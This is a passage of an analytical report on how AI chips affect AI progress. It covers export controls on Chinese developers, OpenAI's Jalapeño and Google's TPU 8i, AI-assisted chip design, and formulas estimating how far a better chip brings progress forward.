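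The chips for agents came too late to have caused the index's faster rise, since Google announced the TPU 8i two years after it began. The index has not clearly changed pace again since that speedup. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. During that time, developers began to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

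Dates can rule out a cause that arrived too late, but longer answers, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all spread within a few months of each other, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed to recent progress. Epoch AI doesn't try to estimate their separate contributions. Longer answers and more reinforcement learning both use a lot of inference hardware.

### A better model from a smaller training run

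OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 137.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, released that August, scores 150.0. At the pace of progress before April 2024, a gain of that size would have taken more than a year and a half. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train.

The explanation is a change in how OpenAI used its chips. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text (pre-training) and then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning (post-training). Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. In its example,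 pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million.

Other leading models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI says that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. Fivefold growth each year would have brought that figure to 56 times GPT-4's by the end of the period. xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored 147.4 in July 2025, slightly below the 148.8 that o3-pro had scored in June, though the two scores' ranges overlap.

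Larger runs still worked, however. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's pre-training computation. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. Its problem was that OpenAI's rivals had found cheaper ways to improve. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

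GPT-5 also needed a great deal of hardware outside its final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and training in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Much of that went into experiments, so GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. A larger model may also generate training text for a smaller one, and it isn't clear which model that computation should count toward.

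The saving in computation was partly temporary. When post-training was 1% of the total, a developer could triple it and add only about 2% to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training computation grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pre-training in about eight months. After that, further gains need more hardware again, which is why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training computation than GPT-5.

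### Chinese developers under export controls

US export controls come closest to an experiment in which some developers get worse hardware than others. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025, it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. If hardware largely determines progress, Chinese models should have fallen further behind.

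The table shows when a Chinese model first passed a leading American model's score, according to Epoch AI data through December 2025.

| American model | Score | Release | First Chinese model with a higher score | Release | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 |
| o1-mini | 136.4 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
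| o1 | 142.3 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | 146.8 | April 2025 | none by mid-December 2025 | – | more than 8 |

These lags are rough because most scores are uncertain by several points. DeepSeek-V2 came within a third of a point of GPT-4 four months before Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4. The lag shrank sharply at first and then grew again, whereas the controls alone might have widened it steadily.

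Results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are similar. Many of the best are Chinese, although American companies publish some too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts open-weight models four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. On hacking tasks, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on those tasks is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

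These lags are shorter than you would expect from the difference in hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world total. If Chinese training runs were a tenth the size of American ones and used equally good methods, Chinese developers would be about 17 months behind, given that training computation grows fivefold a year. A seven-month lag would correspond to American runs only 2.6 times as large as Chinese ones.

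Several things could explain this even if hardware is important. Chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls kept working, and the H20 remained legal until April 2025. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. This comparison ignores memory bandwidth, so it can understate how useful a chip is for running agents.

Smugglers also supplied China with chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about what xAI had at the time, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In a separate investigation, C4ADS (2026) found a consistent pattern of diverted chips and warns that the real volume is almost certainly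 higher than its count.

Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal, and Epoch AI's totals don't include those chips. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

A country that is behind in AI can benefit from the leader's hardware without using it, by training on a stronger model's answers and copying methods that others have already paid to test. This helps most with catching up, so we can't conclude from a short lag that the country could lead with the chips it has.

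Factors other than hardware also lengthen the lag. Chinese and American companies differ in funding, staff and access to data. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so there is no good record from before the controls to compare with. The evidence suggests that restricted hardware need not keep a competent developer more than several months behind, at least if the developer can get chips by other routes. It doesn't show how far behind a developer would be with only the permitted chips.

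### Leading laboratories with different chips

If one type of chip gave a large advantage in training, the laboratory using it should stay ahead. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. The gap between first and third equals about three months of progress at the recent pace. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164.

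The Decoder reports that the lead among AI laboratories changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Anthropic overtook GPT-4 after a year in which it spent only $433 million on computing.

These comparisons are better evidence about the choice between good chips than about the value of good chips in general, because all three companies can buy enormous numbers of recent accelerators. A laboratory whose chips are 20% slower can buy 20–25% more of them to make up for it, and many other differences between the companies could hide an effect of that size.

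### If computation grows more slowly

A slowdown in the growth of computing would be a better test of how much progress depends on hardware. Whitfill and colleagues calculated what might happen to time horizons in that case. Their model has two parts. Effective compute determines the time horizon, and the computation that developers spend on experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the result is:

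growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *r*) × growth of computation

All growth rates are again logarithmic, and *r* is the growth in algorithms for each unit of growth in experiments. If *γ* is 0.454, *r* is 0.95 (a cited estimate for OpenAI) and computation grows 4.2-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every 6.6 months. METR measured a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In this model, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards that horizon falls in the slow period. The gains from computation may diminish, judging by data from the largest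 Llama and Qwen models. If they do, even a one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by seven years instead of two.

In the model, all progress ultimately comes from computation, so faster chips account for the same share of progress as they do of the growth in computation, a fifth to a quarter. This is about twice their share in the earlier calculation, in which algorithms improve on their own.

The weakest assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model is that experiments, rather than researchers' ideas, limit algorithmic progress. They also tried a version in which human researchers matter. In that version, halving the growth of computation slows the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%, so human labour makes little difference. AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference, since their number can grow much faster than a company's staff. The model explicitly excludes a software-only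 acceleration, in which AI systems keep improving algorithms without more computation.

The model also fits 2024 poorly, because horizons began to lengthen faster that year without a matching jump in the growth of training computation. A new method can evidently change the relation between computation and progress, at least for a while.

AI systems' own research may be changing the pace of AI progress again. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, but warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year at the time, so even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show how much of the speedup came from AI systems' research and how much from the hardware they run on.

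## How long does a new chip take to matter?

A new chip takes about three and a half years to go from the start of the project to large numbers in data centres, if OpenAI's first accelerator is a fair guide. Language models already help engineers design circuits and write the chips' software, but they do much less to shorten the months of manufacturing time or relieve the shortage of electricity.

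### From design to data centre

Designers have to choose a chip's balance of arithmetic, memory and networking long before anyone can use it, so Google had to foresee the demand for inference several years ahead. Engineers then describe the circuits in code, check them and turn the code into a physical layout. They send the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer, and a packaging plant mounts each chip next to its HBM. When samples come back, the engineers test them, fix faults and often order a revised version, which has to go through the factory again. The company still has to qualify the chip for mass production, build racks, find a data centre with enough power and write software for each type of model.

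The best-documented recent case is Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. Shan, Xie and Nanos visited OpenAI's laboratory for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and their *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) gives dates for most of the steps. The table combines these with the dates OpenAI (2026) gave when it announced the chip. Dates marked "about" are calculated from reported intervals.

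| Step | Date | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins to hire a chip team | mid-2024 | 0 |
| Initial design begins | about February 2025 | 7 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| First samples reach the laboratory | about May 2026 | 22 |
| Announcement | June 2026 | 23 |
| First benchmark results | August 2026 | 25 |
| First deployment (planned) | by the end of 2026 | 29 |
| Most of the output (planned) | late 2027 | 41 |

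OpenAI says it developed Jalapeño in nine months, but that covers only the time from initial design to tape-out. In a summary line of the same announcement, OpenAI describes the period as "from design to production", though it had only engineering samples at the time. The nine months exclude hiring the team and everything after tape-out, and are 22% of the 41 months in the table.

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* reports that designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years. OpenAI's nine months is about half of that, but the 16 months from its first hires to tape-out is only slightly shorter than the low end of that range. OpenAI believes its development cycle is the fastest ever for an advanced chip of this kind. But Google took only 15 months to get its first TPU, a much simpler chip, into use, about a decade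 before language models could help with chip design.

Nvidia was quicker after tape-out. It taped out Rubin in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño was taped out, and was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers about ten months later, by late August 2026. Jalapeño's first planned deployment is about 13 months after its tape-out. An established chipmaker already has the suppliers, test procedures and customers that a newcomer still needs.

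In the latest news about Jalapeño's deployment, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease. The owner was still discussing loans of billions of dollars to build out the site. Shan and colleagues put the power of a rack of 128 chips and its CPUs at about 161 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would be enough for about 240,000 chips, or fewer if it also has to power the cooling.

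Other laboratories that start now will wait even longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants to design its own chips. At OpenAI's pace, Anthropic would have large numbers of them around early 2030.

### When will customers get the TPU 8i?

Published dates for Google's two newest basic designs, the TPU 8t and 8i, differ by a year. In April 2026, Google promised general availability "later this year". NAND Research's *Google Cloud* gives a date of late 2027 for outside customers. Head Topics' *Google Unveils New TPU 8t and TPU 8tx Chips for AI Workloads* describes an 8t rollout that begins in the first quarter of 2027 and continues for another year and a half.

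General availability will most likely start in the first half of 2027. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware found that Google's product page still listed both chips as "coming soon". Google announced the previous generation, Ironwood, in April 2025, and Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* record its general availability on 31 March 2026, nearly a year later. If the TPU 8i takes as long, it will reach customers in about April 2027. NAND Research doesn't give a source for its later date, and Head Topics is an aggregator that confuses the chips' code names. Still, the two later dates could both be right about part of the rollout, because Google may serve some regions long before others. It can also use the chips for its own models before it sells access to them.

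Because of the delay, nobody outside Google has published a test of the eighth generation. Google's performance figures for the 8i are therefore still not independently verified, eight months after the announcement.

Google can bring out new systems faster than new chips. It announced the TPU 8tx and 8i Max, which reuse the earlier chips, less than seven months after the 8t and 8i. But the new systems had no delivery date either when Google announced them.

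### What have outsiders measured?

OpenAI invited Shan and colleagues to watch Jalapeño run InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. They confirmed the runs in person and found that models on Jalapeño answered a set of school mathematics problems as well as they do on Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied all the speed figures, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests. The results below come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

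| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak throughput per watt (Nvidia = 1) | Top speed per user, Jalapeño (tokens/s) | Top speed per user, Nvidia (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion weights | GB200 | 1.9 | 1,459 | 535 |
| DeepSeek R1, 670 billion weights | GB300 | 1.7 | 700 | 169 |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion weights | GB300 | 1.5 | 694 | 182 |

OpenAI also reports a much larger advantage at the Nvidia systems' top speeds, where Jalapeño delivers between 54 and 104 times the throughput per kilowatt. The ratios are this high because a GPU system reaches its top speed only with tiny batches, which leave most of its capacity unused, while Jalapeño can reach the same speed with much larger ones. The advantage is real for an operator who sells very fast service, but it is weak evidence about the cost of ordinary service.

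On the public models, the advantage at peak throughput shrinks as the models get larger. OpenAI says the advantage grew on its own leading models in internal tests, but outsiders can't check this claim.

The benchmark's workload is also more like a chatbot's than an agent's. Each request has about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, in a single turn. The benchmark doesn't test whether the system keeps a KV cache through a tool call or sends the next request to the chip that holds it. SemiAnalysis has a separate benchmark for this, AgentX, but Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño.

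SemiAnalysis also calls the comparison with the GB200 and GB300 somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño uses newer memory and will compete with Rubin. SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin had in July and about as many per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding in those tests and Jalapeño did not, so Jalapeño could still improve a lot. But both sets of results come from early hardware, and Nvidia had not let SemiAnalysis test Rubin in the same way. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's first chip is competitive, but doesn't yet show that it leads in the work OpenAI most needs it for.

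### Does AI speed up chip design?

OpenAI partly credits its own models for the nine-month design time. Its engineers began using o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to help design the circuits in early 2025. OpenAI estimates that changes its models proposed reduced the circuit area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by 10%. (Shan and colleagues had earlier heard 8% for the vector unit.) One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the finished chip confirmed that the changes worked.

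The models have also improved parts of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent to the factory. OpenAI says the gains amount to about a year of progress in less than five months.

Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that all these gains apply to single blocks of logic, not to whole chips. If the vector and matrix units filled half of Jalapeño's main die, the savings would free about 6% of it. Designers could use the space for more arithmetic units, but these would barely speed up decode, which depends mostly on memory. The chips in training runs have been getting faster by a factor of 1.41 a year, so even if AMD's 14% gain applied to an entire GPU, it would equal less than five months of progress.

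The time AI saved is harder to estimate. Shan and colleagues see Jalapeño's schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also cite heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the time saved by the models "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. Nobody has designed the same chip both with and without AI, so any estimate of AI's contribution is a guess.

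OpenAI has tried to measure the models' skill more carefully on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. It asked several models either to speed up the existing design or to create a new one from written requirements. A design scored zero if it gave wrong outputs or took up more than 16 times the original area. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model tested, had the highest average score on both processors when speeding up the existing designs.

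All five models did better when they started from written requirements than when they improved the existing design. OpenAI suggests this is because a model that starts afresh can leave out features that don't help on the test, such as performance counters and some instructions, so the result may not show that models can invent whole processors. The limit of 16 times the area is also very loose, given that chipmakers value savings of a few percent. Both processors belong to the class found in microcontrollers, which are far smaller than the largest chips a factory can print.

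### How fast is the feedback loop?

AI progress could speed up if better models help design better chips, and those chips lead to better models. But the effect is limited by how long each round takes, because the models that helped design a chip are long out of date by the time it arrives in volume. Models from early 2025 helped design a chip whose production should peak in late 2027, nearly three years later. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, it will rise by about 39 points in that time, three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

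Faster design can shorten the loop only a little. If Jalapeño's nine-month design phase had taken no time, 32 of the 41 months would have remained. The factory and the packaging plant took about six months to turn the layout into samples. The revised version, which is expected to deliver about 25% more performance per watt, was going through the factory in August 2026. OpenAI then had to gather reliability data, which it planned to do with data centre operators through January. A language model may help plan these steps or analyse the results, but it can't get a wafer through the factory much sooner or show in a week how a chip behaves after several months.

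Companies can partly offset the delay by working on several generations of chips at once. OpenAI says its second chip is deep in development and its third is taking shape. Each generation still takes years to arrive, but new ones can appear more often than every three and a half years. Companies can also use the newest models to help with whichever chip is at the design stage.

The loop is much faster in software. Each type of model needs kernels, small programs that specify how the chip carries out operations such as attention. Engineers used to write these by hand, and good kernels for a new chip could take a long time to arrive. OpenAI used its Codex agent to reach high performance within two months on three open models it had not planned to support. Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some speeds more than double in less than two weeks.

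So far, AI's most immediate contribution to hardware is making better use of it. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those of human experts. If these parts took half of the running time, a gain of 1.8 would make the whole model 29% faster, which is more than the savings in circuit area are likely to achieve. An operator can use new kernels as soon as they pass their tests. AI can also write kernels for chips already in data centres, which requires no new wafers or electricity.

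### What holds back the number of chips?

When a better chip is made in place of another, it adds only the difference between their computing outputs. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Jalapeño's main die on the same process as Rubin's, and the dies are about the same size. Both chips also use HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. So when factory capacity is short, each Jalapeño die takes the place of something like a Rubin die.

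Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarcest. The revised Jalapeño does 13.4 petaflops of four-bit arithmetic per die, compared with 17.5 for Rubin, so Rubin makes better use of a wafer for prefill. Jalapeño has more memory bandwidth per die, 15.4 terabytes per second compared with 11, which suits decode. Since both memories run at nearly the same speed per connection, most of Jalapeño's extra bandwidth must come from using more HBM per die, so an HBM shortage would put it at a disadvantage. Jalapeño does better on power, drawing 700 watts, while Rubin draws 900 to 1,150 per die.

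OpenAI chose this balance because it is short of electricity. Shan and colleagues say the company lacks power for its data centres, not money or floor space, and Google and Nvidia both describe power as a limit on the whole industry. The grid connection, cooling and backup supply limit how much power a data centre can use, and expanding them usually takes longer than buying chips. Some companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site, as xAI did for its Colossus 2 data centre.

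When power is the limit, the gain from a new chip equals its advantage in efficiency. Suppose OpenAI fills 300 megawatts with Jalapeño instead of GPUs, and Jalapeño does 1.5 times as much work per watt. OpenAI gains as much as it would from another 150 megawatts of GPUs. The gain could be smaller if Jalapeño is compared with Rubin rather than the older GB300.

Chips without HBM could in principle add to the total supply instead of dividing it differently. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, for example, keeps model weights in SRAM, so if a shortage of HBM limits GPU production, Nvidia can build LPX racks in addition to its GPUs. But the LPX still needs factory capacity and power, which are also in short supply. Even a small model takes up dozens of its chips, and Davies and colleagues found SRAM designs less efficient per watt than those with HBM. In a data centre that already uses all its electricity,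 an LPX rack displaces GPUs just as Jalapeño does. Nvidia also sells the LPX as a companion to GPU racks with HBM, so a shortage of GPUs limits its main use.

OpenAI's purchases suggest how severe the shortage is. *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that OpenAI intended to buy TPUs from Google, one of its closest rivals, on terms not yet final. The report relies on one unnamed person, and OpenAI may also want leverage in price talks with Nvidia. But it fits the public comments of Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, who told Axios that the company needs chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras as well as its own. Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so it can't replace the chips OpenAI uses to develop new models, though it could free some of them by taking over inference work.

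Google has many other buyers for its chips. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including leading AI laboratories. A sale to OpenAI would move computing capacity from one company to another and add to the world's total only if it led Google to have more chips made.

### What if models change before the chip arrives?

A chip that takes three years to arrive has to run models that nobody has invented when its design begins. The argument for programmable hardware that Lu made in March 2026 includes a formula that shows how costly a wrong guess can be. *S* is again the share of the work that keeps changing, *R* the advantage of specialised circuits on the rest, and *x* their fraction of the chip. Compared with a fully programmable chip, the running time is:

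running time = (1 − *S*) ÷ (1 + (*R* − 1) × *x*) + *S* ÷ (1 − *x*)

Suppose specialised circuits are ten times as efficient as programmable ones, and half of the work keeps changing. The best design then gives specialised circuits a sixth of the chip, which cuts the running time by 20% compared with a fully programmable chip. If the changing share has risen to 80% by the time the chip reaches the data centre, the same chip takes 4% longer than a fully programmable one. The ideal design for the new mix would give specialised circuits only about 5% of the chip and save about 2%. In this example, the designer's mistake slows the chip only slightly compared with the ideal design, but the time saving that justified a special chip is gone.

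A designer can lower the risk by specialising for needs that last. Most of Jalapeño's advantages come from moving less data and shortening fixed delays, which helps with almost any language model. OpenAI also decided against separate chips for prefill and decode, although Nvidia and AMD systems gain a lot from separating the two phases. The mix of new input, cached input and output has changed as AI products moved from chatbots to reasoning models to agents, and it also varies during the day. A fixed set of decode chips would stand idle whenever prefill is the bottleneck, while any chip in a uniform pool can take the next request.

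The first tests of this flexibility went well. To run DeepSeek R1, OpenAI needed new kernels for the model's unusual form of attention, and Codex wrote them without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. But all three open models are transformers that write one token at a time, like the models OpenAI designed the chip for. A switch to text diffusion would be a much harder test of the design.

OpenAI has also paid for networking capacity that today's models don't need. Its network can join 2,048 chips in 16 racks into one system. Shan and colleagues estimate that this kind of networking makes up only about 10% of the system's cost, and they see it as preparation for models with 10 to 20 trillion weights or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens.

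## Would better chips bring progress forward once, or keep it faster?

A chip that does 80% more work per dollar would bring AI progress forward by a few weeks to about four months. Progress would then continue at its old pace. The pace would rise only if chips improved more each year than they do now, if they shortened work that has to happen in sequence, or if better AI began to speed up its own development.

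### What a one-time gain is worth

Suppose effective compute, the product of computation and algorithmic gains, grows by a factor *G* each year. A chip that multiplies it once by *k* puts developers where they would otherwise have been some time later:

head start in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *G*

Google claims 80% better performance per dollar for the TPU 8i, so *k* is 1.8. If *G* is 15 (fivefold growth in computation multiplied by threefold improvement in algorithms), the head start is 0.22 years, or 2.6 months. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so this head start equals about 3 points, a quarter of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

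This estimate is generous because it applies the gain to all of a developer's spending on computing. Google Cloud claims the 80% only for inference, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it holds when the chip has to respond quickly, especially with very large mixture-of-experts models. If half of the spending benefits, the same work costs 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.78 times as much. The total gain is then 1.29-fold, worth 1.1 months. The half is a guess; *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for their research.

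The nearest independently measured figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which found that the previous TPU, Ironwood, had up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. A 1.5-fold gain would bring progress forward by 1.8 months.

Some of the gain from a new chip may come from its price rather than its design. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's older TPU v6e had about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But the TPU's price is what Google pays to have it made, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. A company that designs its own chips can therefore get more computing power for the same money, even if the chips are no better than Nvidia's. This brings progress forward only once, when the company stops paying Nvidia's margin.

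### Only gains above the trend count

*G* already includes the yearly improvement in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36–66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives 5.2, which accounts for the fivefold growth in training computation.

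Google announced the TPU 8i a year after Ironwood, and the trend already includes a 1.49-fold gain over that year. Only the remainder of the TPU 8i's 1.8-fold gain, a factor of 1.8 ÷ 1.49 = 1.21, brings progress forward, by about 25 days.

Even 25 days may be too many, because the 49% refers to peak arithmetic and inference hardware has improved faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives one year's growth as 4.6-fold in agent capacity and 2.6-fold in computing capacity, so agent capacity per unit of computing capacity rose about 1.77-fold. If arithmetic per dollar rose 1.49-fold in the same year, agent capacity per dollar rose about 2.6-fold. An 80% gain is below that trend. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different data and periods.

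The switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips shows how hard it would be to see such a gain in measures of capability. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 offered on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. That is a larger gain than Google claims for the TPU 8i, and it applied to the whole market. The part of the gain above the trend was worth about 1.1 months of progress, or 1.3 points on the index. Because the scores are uncertain, we can infer little from the lack of a visible jump about whether the gain was real.

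The table shows how the head start changes with the inputs. The estimate for growth in training computation has a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year. For algorithms, the table uses 2.5-fold and tenfold, two of the estimates that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects.

| Case | Yearly growth, computation × algorithms | Full 1.8-fold gain (months) | Half of spending, 1.29-fold (months) | Above the trend only, 1.21-fold (months) |
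|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 5 × 3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Slow growth | 4 × 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Fast growth | 6 × 10 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 2.7 × 3 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Algorithms depend on computation | 5, which also drives algorithms | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The faster AI progresses, the less time a given chip saves. The last row follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which algorithms improve only through experiments that need computation. If the new chips speed up those experiments as well as training, algorithms also move ahead of schedule some months later. The head start then equals the time computation would have taken to grow 1.8-fold without the new chips.

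### What would change the rate

Progress stays faster if the yearly gain in performance per dollar rises. Suppose performance per dollar had been growing 1.3-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for leading supercomputers, and then began growing 1.8-fold every year. *G* would rise from 15 to 20.8, and the growth rate, measured as ln *G*, would rise by 12%. Starting from the newer figure of 1.49, the growth rate would rise by 7%. Across the cases in the table, the increase ranges from 5% to 12%.

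If progress were 7% faster, ten years of progress would take about nine years and four months. The lead would be eight months by then and still growing, whereas the lead from a single above-trend chip would still be 25 days. But chipmakers would have to repeat the TPU 8i's claimed gain every year, on all kinds of computing. After ten years, a dollar would buy 357 times as much computing as at the start, compared with 54 times at the present rate.

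The formula includes the amount of computation but not how quickly each step finishes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that parts of an experiment have to wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes a technical advance, such as faster-running chips.

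Faster serial computation can change the rate of progress even if tokens get no cheaper. Nobody has published how much of the time between one model and the next goes to computation that has to happen in sequence, but suppose it is a fifth. If new chips do that part twice as fast, each model takes 10% less time and developers complete 11% more generations a year, for as long as they use chips that fast. That is about the same effect as raising the yearly hardware gain from 1.3 to 1.8.

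Trammell also expects limits on how many AI researchers can work usefully at once. If the methods for dividing and combining their work improve too slowly, automating research could raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

### When more computation buys less research

The head-start formula treats every doubling of effective compute as equally useful. Two economic models from November 2026 assume diminishing returns instead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses this equation:

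pace of progress = productivity of research × (computation used for research)^*ε*

Here *ε* is the elasticity, which Gan sets at 0.5, so quadrupling the computation only doubles the pace. Productivity rises as AI models improve, because they help with the research. Gan's model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed.

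In one of Gan's examples, a company halves the share of its computing used for research, and the period lengthens to 22.1 months. By the same equation, if a better chip made computing capacity 1.8 times as large throughout, the period would shorten by 3.1 months, to 14.9 months.

At any given level of capability, research would be 34% faster with the chip (the square root of 1.8 is 1.34). But the period shortens by only 17%, because the chip only brings forward growth in computing capacity, which doubles every six months in the model even without it. Even over a much longer period, the chip could save no more than 5.1 months, the time capacity takes to grow 1.8-fold without it.

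The next table applies Gan's equation with other elasticities, keeping the original period at 18 months.

| Elasticity | Pace after a fourfold increase in research computation | Time saved by a 1.8-fold gain (months) | Time saved by a 1.21-fold gain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 4-fold | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 (Gan's value) | 2-fold | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.4-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |

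Diminishing returns therefore matter, but they don't change the order of magnitude. The inputs are also far from certain. Gan assumed the elasticity, the six-month doubling time and a tenfold rise in research productivity over the period. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan set the initial speed of research to match. He describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates. If computing capacity doubled every nine months, the rate Epoch AI finds for new capacity, the 1.8-fold gain would save 3.5 months instead of 3.1.

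In the same model, a one-time gain from a better chip has a lasting effect if computing capacity stops growing, because later growth can't provide the same gain without the chip. Research then stays 34% faster at each level of capability for as long as capacity is frozen.

Hardware also keeps its value when research stops but chip production continues. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a case where two countries agree to pause development of more capable AI while computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Two years later, it would need 5.7 months, because it would have 16 times the computing capacity. The paper uses the same assumed elasticity and takes the six- and twelve-month figures from the AI Futures Project's example.

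### Can a gain feed on itself?

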